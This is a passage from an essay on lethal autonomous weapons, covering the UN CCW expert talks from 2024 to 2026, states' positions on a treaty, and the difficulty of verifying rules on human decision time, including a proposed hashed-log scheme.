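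Payne's deadline result is relevant to the question of time, but these studies are weak evidence about air combat. The models were choosing policies for whole countries, not deciding whether an aircraft should fire, and nobody has proposed having a chatbot control a CCA's missiles. Payne also had no human players in the same games, so his results don't show that the models were more reckless than people would have been. His results are better evidence against letting a language model advise a leader under time pressure without first testing how it behaves under a deadline.

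### The UN talks

Countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked out what an agreement might contain. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, under the draft, states should limit a weapon's types of target, area of operation, operating time and number of engagements it may carry out alone. The limit on engagements would work like the four-missile cap above.

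The draft set no minimum time for a decision and did not require a person to approve each target. States were to ensure that someone could deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself, so a weapon that nobody could stop might still meet this requirement. In June 2025, the chair had already asked whether people could exercise control before the weapon selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

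The group adopted a final, non-binding report early on 5 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes, and the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The United States wanted flexibility on human judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had asked states in August to keep the requirements that were later dropped. Besides the ban on weapons that target people, it called for a rule allowing autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such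 as tanks and missiles. The military use of other objects can change within hours, since a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also said that whether a system meets the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He distinguished between attacking a particular formation that the attackers have identified and letting the machine choose targets within a class. A CCA with advance authorisation would therefore probably count as an autonomous weapon, as it would under the Pentagon's directive, and a Patriot battery might count even while its crew had it in semi-automatic mode. Turkey stated for the record that it does not accept that control means constant, direct human control, and that it thinks the text allows a machine to protect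 itself within limits that a person authorised beforehand.

The convention's review conference then had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, as Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed. On 21 November 2026, after overnight talks, the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts may recommend making it binding, Anews reports, but the parties do not have to agree.

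Supporters of a treaty have large majorities, but the counts measure different things. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a non-binding resolution, passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument, which need not be binding. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiate a binding instrument in September, and Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* put support for binding rules at around 100 states in November.

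The opponents include the countries whose weapons matter most. Khaama Press reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* reports that diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the Americans looked for a compromise. The American delegation had told the September meeting that states needed more time to work out how existing law applies.

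China's position is less clear. Antena 3 lists it among the countries that supported or were open to a new protocol, but in September its delegate had asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. Antena 3 lists France among the opponents of a binding law, but in September France had been willing to start negotiating an instrument and to accept less. India wanted more discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology.

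The consensus rule keeps the main military powers in the talks and gives each of them a veto. Willing states could instead agree on their own treaty, a risk the group's chair mentioned in The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it would do little to reassure an American pilot about China if China hadn't signed it.

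### Whether anyone could check a rule on decision time

Limits on autonomy are harder to verify than limits on missile silos, because inspectors can count silos from space but can't see how long an operator took to approve a shot. The same aircraft may wait for a person's approval in one mode and fire without it in another, and a software update could switch a whole fleet overnight.

Observers watching a weapon in action would catch only some violations. If a battery launches half a second after its radar first detects an aircraft, nobody can have checked that aircraft before the launch. But the owner could reply that an officer had authorised a class of targets beforehand, which the rule might permit. A launch after 20 seconds proves even less, because software can be programmed to delay a launch that long.

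Records made inside the weapon would be better evidence. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who campaign for limits on such weapons, proposed a system along these lines:

1. For each engagement, the weapon's computer stores the sensor data, the request to the operator, the answer and the times of each.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record, and the owner gives this code to an international body.
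3. If the body later investigates an attack, the owner hands over the record, and inspectors check that it still matches the code.

The owner reveals no secrets until there is an investigation, and can't rewrite the record afterwards. But the code can't show that the record was true when the computer made it. A program could press "approve" after a believable delay that varies as a person's would. Inspectors would need access to the software and hardware to rule this out, and Turkey has already insisted that nothing in the September report requires states to share source code. The December 2025 draft left investigations to each state's own "internal mechanisms", with no outside inspectors.

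Rules about hardware would be easier to check. Investigators can search wreckage for an antenna, as they apparently did in Zaporizhzhia, so a ban on attack drones with no link to an operator could be partly enforceable. Finding an antenna wouldn't prove that anyone was using it, though. Countries can verify decision times in their own forces because they control the logs. Allies might share their logs, but rivals are unlikely to.

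The United States has suggested voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law to these weapons, partly to build confidence. In the example with the table, a country needed to think it more likely than not that its rival had kept human approval. Talks might reassure a country that already thought so but had doubts, though they would probably not persuade one that expected its rival to lie.
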